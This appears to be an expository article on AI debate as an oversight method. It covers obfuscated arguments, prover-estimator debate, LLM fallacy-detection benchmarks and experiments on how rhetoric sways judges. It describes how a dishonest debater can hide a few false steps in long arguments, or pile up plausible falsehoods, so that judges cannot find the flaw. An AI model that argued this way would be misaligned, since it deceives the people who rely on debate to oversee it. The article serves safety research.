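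Prasad and Nguyen rewrote the motions so that each side had an explicit burden of proof. The opposition still won 71.7% of the debates, and the judges were unanimous in only 38.3% of decisions. They could not explain the opposition's advantage. The judges may have expected the motion's supporters to prove it, regardless of the instructions, but nobody tested this. No human experts checked the verdicts, so the experiment also can't show whether penalising silence made them better or worse.

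### What "my opponent found no flaw" is worth

Instead of treating silence as a concession, a judge can treat it as evidence and ask how strong it is. Suppose the judge thinks there is a 0.6 chance that the defender's answer is correct. A critic looks for a flaw and reports none. Suppose also that the critic never objects falsely, so a correct answer always meets with silence. The calculation is the same one that gave the value of a trial that finds no damage. If the critic would find a flaw in a wrong answer 90% of the time, silence raises the judge's belief to:

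0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1) ≈ 0.94

If the critic would find a flaw only 10% of the time, its chance of missing one is 0.9 instead of 0.1, and the judge's belief rises only to about 0.63. The defender can say "My opponent found no flaw" in both cases, but it is a good argument only when the critic would probably have found one. In consultancy there is no opponent, so the absence of an objection leaves the judge's belief at 0.6.

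A real debater has every reason to object, whether or not the answer is correct. If the critic always objects, silence never occurs, and the judge has to decide whether any objection survived the reply. This inference is harder because the judge must recognise a real flaw among invented ones, but it still depends on the chance that a flaw would have come to light if there were one.

The judge can't tell from the transcript how likely the critic was to find an error if there was one. A critic's record on other arguments helps only if those arguments were about as hard to check. A critic who catches nine out of ten errors in short arguments about drug trials may catch far fewer in a long argument about liver chemistry. One way to measure the critic's chance of finding an error is to plant errors in arguments of the same kind and length as the one being judged, and count how many the critic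 finds.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

A dishonest debater has an incentive to make flaws hard to find. Barnes and Christiano tested debate with human debaters and judges, and reported in *Debate update* (2020) that dishonest debaters could often do this. They called the result an obfuscated argument, meaning a long argument with a few false steps that are enough to make it fail. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which steps are false, so the honest debater can only say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

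Their simplest illustration concerns RSA-2048, a huge number that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that it has factors, but nobody knows a quick way to find them on an ordinary computer. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, and splits this into the claims that there is no prime factor below some number X and that there is none above it. The honest debater knows that one half must be false, but saying which would be a step towards factoring the number. The dishonest debater can then split whichever half the debate pursues. The counting-primes debate described earlier worked because Bob could always tell which half was wrong, which nobody can do here.

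Barnes and Christiano don't think this case would fool a careful judge. The honest side could explain that errors in a short proof about a primality test are much easier to find than hidden factors, so failing to find an error would be much stronger evidence for the honest argument than for the dishonest one. They worry about cases where no such explanation is available. They constructed obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying, which involved things like icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string, and could see no way to distinguish these arguments from honest ones.

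A dishonest debater doesn't need to know much to use this method. The debater starts with an answer and looks for a related, supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater asserts that claim, defends it with another chosen the same way, and repeats the process. After many rounds, the debater has either arrived at something true or collected enough plausible falsehoods to support almost anything.

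Honest arguments can look just as bad to the judge. Barnes and Christiano laid out two honest arguments that each had about 30 steps with less than half of the structure filled in. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 30 independent steps should be only 74% sure that they are all correct. A dishonest opponent can then say that there is probably an error somewhere, which is exactly what an honest opponent would say about a false argument. If the judge checks a few steps, they will all be correct in the honest argument, and almost always in the dishonest one too.

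Asking each side to write out its whole argument for checking may not work. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version people can follow may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own computation is short. Experts are often in a similar position. A toxicologist who has seen hundreds of similar molecules may be justifiably confident that one is dangerous, but unable to turn that experience into steps a layperson could check.

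Barnes and Christiano found remedies for several other tricks, but not for obfuscation. They countered ambiguity by letting a debater question a saved copy of the opponent that had not seen the later debate. They discouraged debaters from raising the same question repeatedly by deducting a small part of the score for choosing what to discuss next. This penalty also discourages a critic from asking critical questions without end.

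An obfuscated argument lowers the chance that a critic finds the flaw. If one step in a hundred is false and the critic can check ten at random, that chance is 10%, and the critic's silence raises the judge's confidence in the argument only from the earlier 0.6 to 0.63. The judge still has to give a verdict, which then depends on who bears the burden of proof. False but tangled arguments win if an argument stands until somebody finds its flaw, and true but complicated ones lose if the judge rejects every argument too long to check. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge may be able to trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough to survive a few flaws.

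### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues respond by changing what the honest side has to do. One system, the prover, defends an answer. The other, the estimator, says how likely each part of the argument is to be true, but doesn't have to locate a flaw. The prover then has to show that these probabilities are wrong. If neither side can find a mistake in the other's position, the estimator wins.

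A debate runs as follows:

1. The prover states an answer, and the estimator gives a probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and names a few subclaims that would settle the claim.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. These imply a new probability for the original claim. If it differs from the estimator's earlier one, the prover gains in proportion to the gap for having named the right direction, and loses as much for having named the wrong one.
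5. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 to 4 repeat for it, with larger rewards each time.
6. In the last round, the judge checks a simple claim directly, and the prover gains or loses according to how far the estimator's probability was from the judge's finding.

Suppose drug A is safe, but a dishonest estimator gives this a probability of only 0.3. The prover answers "too low" and offers three large independent trials, any two of which would be enough to establish safety. If the estimator gives each trial a 0.9 chance of having found no damage, the implied probability of safety is about 0.97, and the prover is rewarded for the gap between 0.97 and 0.3. To stay consistent with 0.3, the estimator has to give each trial a chance of about 0.36. The prover then picks one trial, the judge reads in its report that it found no damage, and the estimator is wrong by 0.64. The estimator can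 therefore keep a false estimate of the main claim consistent only by giving a false estimate of a supporting claim. Rewards grow from round to round, so exposing that false estimate makes up for whatever the prover lost in earlier rounds.

Now suppose that the drug is toxic and the prover offers ten subclaims that must all be true for its conclusion to hold. Exactly one is false, and nobody knows which. The estimator can consistently give each subclaim a probability of 0.9 and the conclusion a probability of 0. If the prover picks a subclaim and bets that 0.9 is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, which averages to zero. The tangled argument no longer helps the prover, because the prover doesn't know which subclaim is false either.

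Code review is a more practical example. A reviewer who can't find the bug in a large program may still have a good idea of which parts are likely to fail, and can ask for tests of those parts. The programmer then has to supply enough tests to show that the program probably works, even if some of the tests prove little.

### The guarantee and the stability assumption

The guarantee has two halves. Let d be the number of layers of subclaims. The number ρ measures how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in the subclaims, and η is a margin of error that the estimator can shrink by computing more. Leaving aside a small share of questions on which the assumptions fail, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that:

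- an honest prover can secure an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful the estimator is;
- against any prover there is an estimator that holds the average payoff to at most (share of correct answers)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

A prover who is right on 60% of questions can therefore expect at most about 60% of what an honest prover can get. If training makes the estimator adapt fully to each version of the prover, the prover does best by answering almost every question correctly.

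The honest prover's half of the result requires that the prover can answer every subclaim and that the argument is stable. Suppose each subclaim is misjudged with probability at most ε. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion is then wrong with probability at most ρε, however the errors are related. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If two thirds of the studies do, the claim holds unless errors affect a sixth of all studies, which is a quarter of the favorable ones. A one-in-four chance of error in each favorable study could therefore overturn the majority, so ρ is 4.

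An argument that needs all of its steps is much more fragile than one that needs only some of them. With ten steps, a 10% chance of error in each can make the conclusion certainly false, as in the tangled case above, so ρ is 10. If a conclusion needs only three of five subclaims and all five are true, ρ is 5/3. In a debate with six layers of five subclaims each, a critic searching at random would need about 15,600 debates on average to find one hidden flaw. When ρ is 5/3, the number of debates needed for a useful training signal is closer to (5/3)^6, or about 21.

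In the drug A debate, a defender with five independent trials, any three of which would be enough, has a stable argument, while one who relies on a twenty-step account of how the liver breaks the drug down has an unstable argument, even if every step is true. The estimator can reject the conclusion by placing a small doubt on each step, and the prover can't recover much by disputing any one doubt. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this limitation because the protocol cannot tell true unstable arguments from false ones. They suggest that debaters might supply computer-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument, where the conclusion depends on every step, and keep this kind of debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. Nobody knows how many important questions have stable arguments.

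The estimator's half has limits too. The guarantee concerns average payoffs, so the wrong side can still win a particular debate. The computation the estimator needs includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step, and going from five subclaims to ten multiplies that factor by about 33,000. The estimator must also be able to use the prover's own abilities, so the result doesn't cover a prover much stronger than its opponent. The proof shows that a good estimator exists but doesn't give a way to train one. It constructs the estimator by consulting the correct answers at every step, and having those answers would make a debate unnecessary. The July 2026 version repairs the proof by correcting an error in the original definition of stability.

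Even perfectly trained debaters would depend on the judge's check in the last round, which the theory treats as the truth. The claim that reaches the judge might be "This toxicologist is qualified to assess liver damage". If the toxicologist is a specialist in skin reactions, but the judge is impressed and accepts the claim, the prover receives the largest reward of the debate for a faulty appeal to authority. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list systematic human error among the problems their protocol leaves open.

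## Whether language models can separate sound from faulty uses of one form

When the judge is a language model, researchers can test directly whether it would accept the skin specialist as readily as the liver specialist. They show it sound and faulty arguments of the same form, outside any debate, and ask which are fallacious.

In *Detecting Argumentative Fallacies in the Wild*, an early test of this kind, Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2023) wrote one sound and one faulty short argument for each of seven of Walton's schemes. For expert opinion, the sound argument cites a professor of virology on how viruses spread, while the faulty one cites Stephen Hawking, a physicist, as an expert on AI. For personal attacks, the sound argument uses a student's record of cheating to cast doubt on his claim that someone else copied his exam, while the faulty one uses a chief executive's drink-driving conviction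 from college to cast doubt on a sales report.

The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on labelled snippets from Reddit and US presidential debates, but gave GPT-4 only a prompt. They tested each model with two sets of possible answers, one with four fallacy names and "none", and the other with just "fallacy" and "none".

When GPT-4 had to choose a name, it flagged all seven faulty arguments and five of the seven sound ones. With only two answers to choose from, it again flagged all seven faulty arguments, but only two sound ones, both personal attacks. RoBERTa did much worse with two answers, flagging six faulty arguments and five sound ones.

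The ranking was reversed on ordinary test items from Reddit and the presidential debates. With two possible answers, RoBERTa scored 79.6 and GPT-4 scored 51.1, on a scale where 100 means every label is right and random guessing scored 46.4. A good score on ordinary items therefore did not show that a model could tell the pairs apart.

Both models are now old, and seven pairs are too few to measure anything precisely. The two arguments in a pair also differ in topic. For example, the sound appeal to popular opinion concludes that humans are warming the climate, while the faulty one concludes that the Earth may be flat. A model could get that pair right by rejecting the flat-Earth conclusion, without evaluating either argument.

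### What the benchmarks leave out

Singh, Pathak and Singh (2026), in *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection*, offer an explanation for such mismatches. A fallacy detector has to decide whether an argument is fallacious, which they call detection, and name the fallacy, which they call classification. They argue that the standard benchmarks mostly reward recognising the scheme, a skill needed only for classification.

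*A Dataset of News Comments with Common Logical Fallacies* (Yeh, Wan and Huang, 2024) introduces CoCoLoFa, a set of 7,706 comments on 648 news articles. Crowd workers wrote the comments with help from a language model. Each comment is labelled either "none" or with one of eight fallacy types, which include appeal to authority, slippery slope and hasty generalisation. Researchers usually measure over-flagging as the share of "none" items that a detector calls fallacious.

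That share means little if the "none" items look nothing like fallacies. To check, two annotators sorted 183 of them from four benchmarks: CoCoLoFa, a collection of Reddit comments, a fallacy-writing game called Argotario, and *MAFALDA* (2023), a set of texts labelled by experts. Of these items, 85 were fragments, questions or off-topic remarks rather than arguments. Another 95 were arguments that used none of the schemes behind the fallacy types, and only three were sound uses of one of those schemes.

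A detector can therefore label nearly all the "none" items correctly by checking whether a familiar scheme is present, even if it treats every appeal to authority as a fallacy. The samples are small, with only 30 items from CoCoLoFa, so the exact share of matched arguments is uncertain, but such arguments were scarce in all four benchmarks.

When Yeh and colleagues built the CoCoLoFa dataset, they asked workers to write fallacies, but some wrote sound arguments of the same form instead. Experts found 12 of these among 237 comments. According to Singh and colleagues, the CoCoLoFa team considered checking comments against critical questions but decided that the rate was too low to justify it.

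### Matched arguments and a control

Since the benchmarks contained so few matched sound arguments, Singh and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write them. For each fallacious comment, it wrote a new argument that kept the scheme, topic, conclusion, casual tone and approximate length but repaired the fault. If the original cited a talk-show host on the climate, for example, the new one might cite a climatologist. They instructed Gemini to add no more credentials than the repair needed and to avoid phrases such as "Studies show". They also told it not to copy distinctive phrases, because a detector might react to leftover words from a known fallacy.

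A high rate of flags on these arguments would still be hard to interpret. A detector might flag them because AI-written text looks unusual, or because careful arguments are harder to judge than stray remarks. Gemini therefore wrote a second argument for each comment, on the same topic and at the same length, but with a different scheme. For the climate comment, the wrong-scheme argument might rely on a chain of consequences and cite nobody.

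If the detector responds to the scheme, it should label the matched argument an appeal to authority but not the wrong-scheme one, whereas if it responds to AI writing or to difficulty, it should treat both alike. The researchers therefore compared how often the detector gave each kind of argument the name of the original fallacy. A second language model, DeepSeek, removed arguments that did not follow their instructions, which left 655 matched and 738 wrong-scheme arguments from CoCoLoFa.

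The main detector was ModernBERT, another small language model, trained on CoCoLoFa. It flagged 16.6% of the benchmark's own "none" items and 58.9% of the matched sound arguments. It applied the original fallacy's name to matched arguments 40.9 percentage points more often than to wrong-scheme ones. It labelled wrong-scheme arguments by the scheme they used 85.9% of the time and by the original fallacy 0.4% of the time.

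A detector trained and tested on Reddit comments still flagged 62.0% of the matched arguments, compared with 5.7% of the ordinary "none" items, so unfamiliar text does not explain the effect. The effect varied by argument type. On Argotario material, the CoCoLoFa detector flagged 78.8% of sound appeals to authority but only 3 of 44 sound generalisations. Appeals to nature showed the weakest effect on CoCoLoFa, perhaps because the word "natural" identifies them whichever scheme an argument uses.

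The two sets of arguments were less alike than they were meant to be. Gemini had instructions to check that a reader would recognise the new scheme in a wrong-scheme argument, but no such instructions for the matched ones. This may be one reason the detector flagged 93.5% of the wrong-scheme arguments, an even higher rate than for the matched ones. DeepSeek also never checked whether the wrong-scheme arguments were sound. Neither difference explains why the labels followed the scheme so closely.

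Singh and colleagues conclude that the detector has learned which scheme an argument uses, "not whether it uses it correctly". That may be slightly too strong. A rough calculation from the detector's overall accuracy suggests that it flags about 85% of the real fallacies in CoCoLoFa. If so, its discrimination is about 0.26 against matched arguments and about 0.68 against the benchmark's own "none" items. The ordinary test, which uses the "none" items, would then make the detector's discrimination look more than twice as high as it is.

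### Asking for a name, or for yes or no

A detector trained on CoCoLoFa could have learned this tendency from its training data. Singh and colleagues therefore gave the same arguments to three general-purpose models with no such training: Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, and Qwen3.6-27B, a mid-sized model with downloadable weights. In one version of the prompt, the model had to choose one of the eight fallacy names or "none". In the other, it only had to answer yes or no when asked if the argument was fallacious. The gaps below show, in percentage points, how much more often a model flagged matched sound arguments than ordinary "none" items.

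| Model | "None" items flagged, naming prompt | Matched arguments flagged, naming prompt | Gap, naming prompt | Gap, yes-or-no prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.1% | 37.6% | +13.5 | −7.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 53.9% | 66.6% | +12.6 | −33.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.5% | 33.0% | +0.5 | −25.6 |

With the naming prompt, both Claude models flagged matched arguments more often than ordinary items, though the gap was much smaller than ModernBERT's 42 points. Qwen flagged the two about equally often, but its labels still followed the scheme. It gave the original fallacy's name to matched arguments 25.5 points more often than to wrong-scheme arguments. The difference was 31.0 points for Sonnet and 45.6 for Haiku.

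Singh and colleagues infer that the effect weakens as models become more capable, but two models from one company are weak evidence for a trend. All three models also had to answer with only a label, so the experiment doesn't measure how well they would do if they could reason before answering.

With the yes-or-no prompt, the gap reversed for both Claude models and turned clearly negative for Qwen, probably because most ordinary "none" items do not fit any of the eight names. When a model has to choose from the list, it must answer "none" for a comment it rates as badly reasoned if no name fits, whereas the yes-or-no prompt lets it reject the comment on any ground. A matched argument does fit one of the names, so a model choosing from the list may pick that name even though the reasoning is good.

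This matters for how designers instruct a judge. A judge told to list the fallacies in a debate has to start from names, and may mark down the liver specialist because "appeal to authority" is on the list. GPT-4's results in 2023 are consistent with this. When it didn't have to name anything, it flagged fewer sound arguments and still caught all seven faulty ones.

However, the yes-or-no prompt may not be better. Singh and colleagues gave the three models no known fallacies to label, so we don't know how many faulty arguments the models would have caught with either prompt. The matched arguments were also more polished than raw comments from the internet. A model that approved any well-written argument would produce the same reversal, and it would be a poor judge of debaters who write well. A designer would need to test the exact wording of the instructions on sound and faulty arguments that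 are equally polished.

### Whether the constructed arguments are sound

Some matched arguments might have contained subtle fallacies, which the detector would be right to flag, so Singh and colleagues asked three undergraduate volunteers to judge 72 of them. The volunteers saw each argument with its scheme and critical question, but not the detector's answer. By majority vote, they judged 67 of the 72 sound. The detector flagged 30 (57%) of the 53 arguments from CoCoLoFa that the volunteers judged sound, close to its rate on the whole set.

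The researchers had also hidden eight known fallacies among the arguments, and the volunteers caught seven, seven and six of them. People without special training can evidently do this task fairly well when they have the right critical question. The detector never saw the question, so comparing its results with theirs is unfair. The 72 arguments had also already passed DeepSeek's check, so few were likely to be faulty.

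A separate panel judged only 31 of 40 wrong-scheme arguments to be sound, so some of the detector's flags on that set were correct, and the 93.5% rate does not measure over-flagging. The comparison of labels is still valid, because calling a slippery slope argument an appeal to authority is wrong even if the argument is unsound.

To test the detector without AI-written arguments, the researchers searched the "none" items of three benchmarks for sound arguments that used one of the eight schemes. They picked 25 candidates, and annotators confirmed 10. The three from the earlier audit brought the total to 13. The detector flagged 7 of the 13, compared with 21 of 110 arguments that used none of the schemes and 5 of 85 items that were not arguments. It labeled one of the seven, a citation of the scientific consensus on climate change, an appeal to majority. GPT-4 had made the opposite mistake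 in 2023, when it labeled an argument from the agreement of climate scientists an appeal to authority. Consensus among experts combines the two forms, so a detector that classifies by form could give it either label.

With only thirteen cases, the range of uncertainty is wide, from about 29% to 77%. Singh and colleagues also warn that their larger figures do not estimate how a detector would perform in everyday use, because the rate on constructed arguments depends partly on how the generator writes them. They did not test whether training on such arguments improves a detector.

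The released dataset of these arguments, Scheme Foils, has 1,393 items based on CoCoLoFa and 776 based on Reddit, and includes the original fallacious comments where licences allow. A researcher could therefore give a judge both arguments in a pair and measure how well it tells them apart.

### Over-flagging and missed fallacies

Another way to get harder "none" items is to find real comments that resemble fallacies. Touché's *Fallacy Detection 2026* (2026), a competition between research teams, took such comments from Reddit. Each non-fallacious item had to resemble one of eight fallacy types without committing the fallacy, as a legitimate appeal to authority does.

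Singh and colleagues ran their CoCoLoFa detector on these items, and it flagged 26.2%, compared with 16.3% of ordinary "none" items from Reddit and 42.9% of the matched arguments written for Reddit comments. The items chosen for resemblance were therefore harder for the detector than ordinary items but easier than constructed counterparts. The comparison is loose, because the Touché items are not counterparts of particular fallacies and differ from the constructed ones in other ways.

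The competition also published how many real fallacies each system caught, so we can compare that with over-flagging. The table gives official results from Touché (2026) for four systems. The last column is the first rate minus the second. This difference equals discrimination if flagged arguments get a weight of 0 and all others get a weight of 1, although the sound and faulty items here are not matched pairs.

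| System | Real fallacies caught | Sound arguments flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| llm-court-01 (1st place) | 78.3% | 16.9% | 0.61 |
| st1-base (2nd place) | 63.5% | 12.7% | 0.51 |
| base, by team "ooooooo" (10th place) | 92.2% | 55.1% | 0.37 |
| Organisers' language-model baseline (12th place) | 77.4% | 77.1% | 0.00 |

The winner and the organisers' baseline caught almost the same share of fallacies. But the baseline flagged sound arguments as often as fallacious ones, so its flags don't change the odds that an argument is fallacious. A flag from the winner multiplies those odds by about 4.6.

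Ranking systems by over-flagging alone is just as misleading. It would put st1-base ahead of the winner, although st1-base missed more than a third of the fallacies, and it would put a system that never flagged anything ahead of both. Systems can differ greatly in how readily they flag. In one analysis for *MAFALDA*, the older model Falcon marked 625 passages as fallacious, while GPT-3.5 marked 199.

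All four systems in the table worked from comments that the organisers had rewritten only to make them self-contained. Teams could also use an "enhanced" version, in which Claude Opus 4.6 had made the fallacy, if there was one, "more explicit and central", according to the guidelines for participants (Touché, 2026). For example, one commenter had called Honda overrated because two of its cars broke down. In the enhanced comment, the two cars become "all the proof anyone needs" and every Honda on the road is a "ticking time bomb".

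With the enhanced text, the best system caught 96.5% of the fallacies and flagged only 5.1% of the sound arguments. Those scores are little evidence of judgement, because a simple program that only weighs which words occur scored 0.875 out of 1 on the enhanced text, while the best system on the plainer text scored 0.807. The rewriting had evidently made much of the answer detectable from word choice alone. It also moved the comments closer to the textbook fallacies that Boudry doubts people commit.

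On the plainer text, naming a fallacy seems to have been easier than detecting one. The best system scored 0.859 at choosing among the eight types for arguments already known to be fallacious. A random guess would be right one time in eight on that task, compared with half the time when deciding whether an argument is fallacious.

Broader collections of tests don't fill the gap. *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026) combined 33 existing datasets into 46 tasks and tested eleven language models on them, including GPT-4.1. It gives scores on individual fallacy tasks for three of the models. With a few examples in its prompt, the strongest of the three, Llama-3.3-70b, scored 0.87 out of 1 at detecting personal attacks but only 0.51 at naming which of thirteen fallacies was present. None of the three scored above 0.13 at finding fallacies in US presidential debates, where they had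 to mark exactly the right words.

A model could get the high score on personal attacks by recognising insults, without considering whether the person's character bears on the claim. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence describe the attacks in the underlying data as comments that Reddit moderators removed for being rude or hostile. The task of naming thirteen fallacies has no "none" answer, so it can't measure how often models flag sound arguments as faulty.

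Asking the models to reason step by step often lowered their scores on these tasks, but this is weak evidence that reasoning hurts, because one of the three, Qwen3-32b, ran out of its allotted space before answering in 78% of cases, and Ajjour and colleagues gave those cases a random label. Bytyqi and Hautli (2025), in *The Facts Speak for Themselves*, found that large language models generally lag behind smaller models trained for the task at classifying fallacies, even textbook examples. That may be the wrong comparison for choosing a judge, because in 2023 RoBERTa was the better model on ordinary items but the worse one on the pairs.

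### One argument at a time, or two sides

All these tests show a model a short text and ask for a label. Nobody replies to the argument, and the model can't ask for a missing fact. If the text says only that a climatologist supports a claim, the model has to take her expertise on trust. In a debate about drug A, the critic could reveal the skin specialist's field, but could also call the liver specialist's testimony an "appeal to authority". A judge that already tends to flag arguments from authority might be easy to persuade, or the defender's answer might correct the judge.

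A debate judge also has a different task. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the judge reads six speeches about a detective story, three from each side, and then names the culprit without having to label any of the arguments. A model might call the skin specialist's endorsement fallacious when asked and still be swayed by it.

Over-flagging matters more when it weakens one debater's case more than the other's. If both debaters rely equally on experts and analogies, a judge that discounts all of them may still choose correctly on the remaining evidence. But suppose the liver specialist's endorsement is the only good evidence that drug A is safe. An undecided judge that dismisses it stays undecided, and anything the critic says could then decide the debate.

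The crowd workers who wrote the benchmark comments were not trying to get past a particular detector. Debaters in training will tend to keep the faulty arguments that their judge fails to flag, however rare these are in a benchmark. An average score on the benchmark therefore can't predict how often faulty arguments will get past the judge in debates. To measure this, researchers would have to train debaters against the judge, or place sound and faulty versions of the same argument in whole debates and compare the verdicts.

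## Whether fallacious arguments change verdicts

In a study published in October 2026, Liu and colleagues at Brown University tested how a faulty argument affects human judges' verdicts, which tests of labelling can't measure. They gave some judges a debate containing the faulty argument, gave others the same debate without it, and compared their verdicts.

### The detective-story experiment

In each debate, one language model accused the true culprit in a detective story and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers produced one ordinary debate for each of four stories, plus 64 altered debates in which one side's arguments and rebuttals used one of four rhetorical techniques: logical fallacies, technical jargon, extra length, or anchoring, which keeps the judge's attention on the facts that came first. The culprit's accuser used the technique in half of the altered debates, and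 the innocent suspect's accuser used it in the other half. Each of the 369 participants read one debate and named the culprit. Those who were right received a 50-cent bonus.

Judges chose the altered side about 59% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the techniques had no effect. Liu and colleagues estimate the shift at 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2.

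The published counts imply that about 60% of judges named the culprit when the culprit's accuser used a technique, compared with about 43% when the innocent suspect's accuser used one. The two effects cancelled out, so accuracy was just over 51% in both the altered and ordinary debates. They might not cancel out in training, because a debater with a false answer has fewer good arguments and more reason to rely on rhetoric.

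The evidence on fallacies alone is much weaker. Among the 76 people who judged debates with fallacies, the shift was 7.1 points, with an interval from −3.9 to 18.0, which is not statistically significant. The other three techniques gave shifts of 7.2 to 11.1 points, none significant on its own. The experiment is good evidence that rhetoric of some kind moves human judges, but its results for fallacies are compatible with a large effect or none. The researchers would have needed several times as many judges to detect a 7-point shift reliably.

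### What judges noticed and relied on

After the verdict, the researchers asked participants whether they had noticed bias, meaning features of style or reasoning that might influence a judge. Of those who read an altered debate, 55% said they had, but so did 49% of those who read an ordinary one. Only 30% of the altered-debate readers could say which side was altered, and 11% could also identify the technique. For debates altered with fallacies, the figures were 24% and 8%.

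Judges who correctly named the altered side were less likely to have sided with it (48%, compared with 63% of the others), but their verdicts were about as accurate (52%, compared with 51%). Because the altered side was right in half of the debates, turning against it lost about as many correct verdicts as it gained. It is also unclear whether these judges noticed the alteration before deciding, since someone who has already decided against a side may look back on its arguments as biased. Judges who said they were familiar with the technique sided with the altered side as often as those who were not.

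Speaking order seemed to matter more than any technique. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, the order was fixed within each story, and that side spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. The two stories where it spoke first may have been easier, and only a repeat with the order swapped could settle this.

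Speaking order also complicates the main result. The first speaker won 71% of ordinary debates, 67% of debates in which it used a technique, and 50% of debates in which the second speaker used one. On these figures, the techniques helped only second speakers. But only 72 people read ordinary debates, so the drop from 71% to 67% could easily be chance.

The researchers also analysed 242 written explanations. The 56 judges who relied mainly on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, and the rest 46%. Most of this advantage came from one story, about a missing necklace, in which heel marks in a carpet pointed to the culprit and an innocent colonel's large pockets made him look suspicious. In that story, 85% of the judges who relied on physical evidence were right, compared with 25% of the others. In a story about a missing quarterback, judges who relied on physical evidence did slightly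 worse than the others, and in the remaining two stories hardly anyone mentioned it. The results are therefore weak support for telling judges to look for physical evidence. Relying on it also didn't protect judges from rhetoric, since those who did so chose the altered side 69% of the time.

### What the fallacy condition measures

Each debate in the fallacy condition used one of seven named fallacies, such as the straw man, which attacks a distorted version of the opponent's claim, or the hasty generalisation. In the ordinary version, the same side argued from the same evidence without the fallacy. No debate contained a sound argument of the same form as the fallacy, such as a generalisation from enough cases. The experiment therefore measured susceptibility, or how far a faulty argument moves a judge. Measuring discrimination also requires testing how far such a sound argument moves that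 judge.

Suppose three panels of judges each hear three versions of the drug A debate. In one version nobody cites an expert, in another the defender cites the skin specialist, and in the third the defender cites the liver specialist. The table gives invented percentages of judges who decide the drug is safe.

| Panel | No expert | Skin specialist | Liver specialist | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
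| Weighs the expert's field | 50% | 57% | 70% | 13 points |
| Trusts any expert a little | 50% | 57% | 57% | 0 points |
| Ignores all experts | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

A test with only faulty arguments covers the first two columns of percentages. It doesn't distinguish the first panel from the second, and it ranks the panel that ignores all experts above both.

How Liu and colleagues selected debates also affects what the 7.1 points mean. They showed every altered debate to six language models and compared each model's verdict with its verdict on the ordinary version. They kept the debate only if at least one model moved towards the altered side and none moved away. An AI rater also had to give both sides at least 27 points out of 30 for qualities that included evidence and logic. The fallacies that people read had therefore already passed as good debating, which puts them near the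 "sweet spot" where Novella thinks most real fallacies lie. The result can't show how much an average fallacy would move people. It may be more informative about AI debate, because training also keeps whatever works on the judge.

The models differed widely in how often their own verdicts moved towards the side that used fallacies. Each model could move that way in only eight of the sixteen fallacy debates, because in the other eight it had already favored that side in the ordinary version. GPT-5.4 moved in six of its eight and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview in one. The selection rule inflates these counts, so they can't be compared with the human result, and eight debates are too few to rank the models.

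### Questions with and without a right answer

Earlier experiments on language models used a single persuader instead of two debaters. Payandeh, Pluth and colleagues (2023), in *How susceptible are LLMs to Logical Fallacies?*, presented a test called LOGICOM. GPT-3.5 argued for 200 claims on controversial subjects, such as whether it should be illegal to declaw a cat, and tried to convince either GPT-4 or another copy of GPT-3.5 over as many as ten rounds. When the persuader argued normally, it convinced GPT-4 of 37% of the claims on average, and when it used fallacies, 67%. For GPT-3.5 the figures were 29% and 37%. (The paper's summary puts the increases at 69% for GPT-4 and 41% for GPT-3.5, but these averages imply about 81% and 28%.)

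LOGICOM compares fallacious persuasion with reasoned persuasion, though the arguments aren't matched in form. Its main weakness is the choice of questions. The 200 claims are 100 pairs of opposites, and Payandeh and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on which side of each pair is correct, so a change of verdict can't be counted as an error. A model that changes its verdict on declawing cats, for example, may have exchanged one defensible position for another. LOGICOM also treats false information as a type of fallacy, but a model that accepts an invented statistic may have reasoned well from a false premise.

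Shen, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Truth or Sophistry?*, introduced a successor called LoFa, which uses 1,952 factual questions, such as which element is most abundant in the Earth's crust. The test has three steps:

1. The model answers the question. The test continues only if the answer is right.
2. The model reads a false claim with no argument for it, such as that the most abundant element is silicon. The test stops if the model accepts it.
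3. The model faces up to three rounds of fallacious argument for the false claim and answers the question again after each.

If V is the number of questions that pass the first two steps, the resistance score after k rounds is:

LFR@k = (number of those questions on which the model has not switched to a wrong answer after k rounds) / V

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, withstands the bare claim on 60 of them, and still hasn't given a wrong answer on 45 of those after three rounds. Its LFR@3 is 45/60, or 75%. Expressing uncertainty counts as resistance.

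The first two steps keep ignorance and simple deference from affecting the score, but they also mean that each model is scored on a different set of questions. A model that changes its least stable answers at the second step is then tested with fallacies only on its more stable ones, which makes it look more resistant than it is.

The tested models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The table shows the average LFR@3 over four sets of questions for three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. Sizes are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

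| Fallacy | 8 billion | 70 billion | 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivocation | 26% | 20% | 29% |
| Straw man | 44% | 45% | 57% |
| Appeal to authority | 59% | 72% | 80% |
| Slippery slope | 75% | 87% | 88% |
| Circular reasoning | 77% | 83% | 93% |

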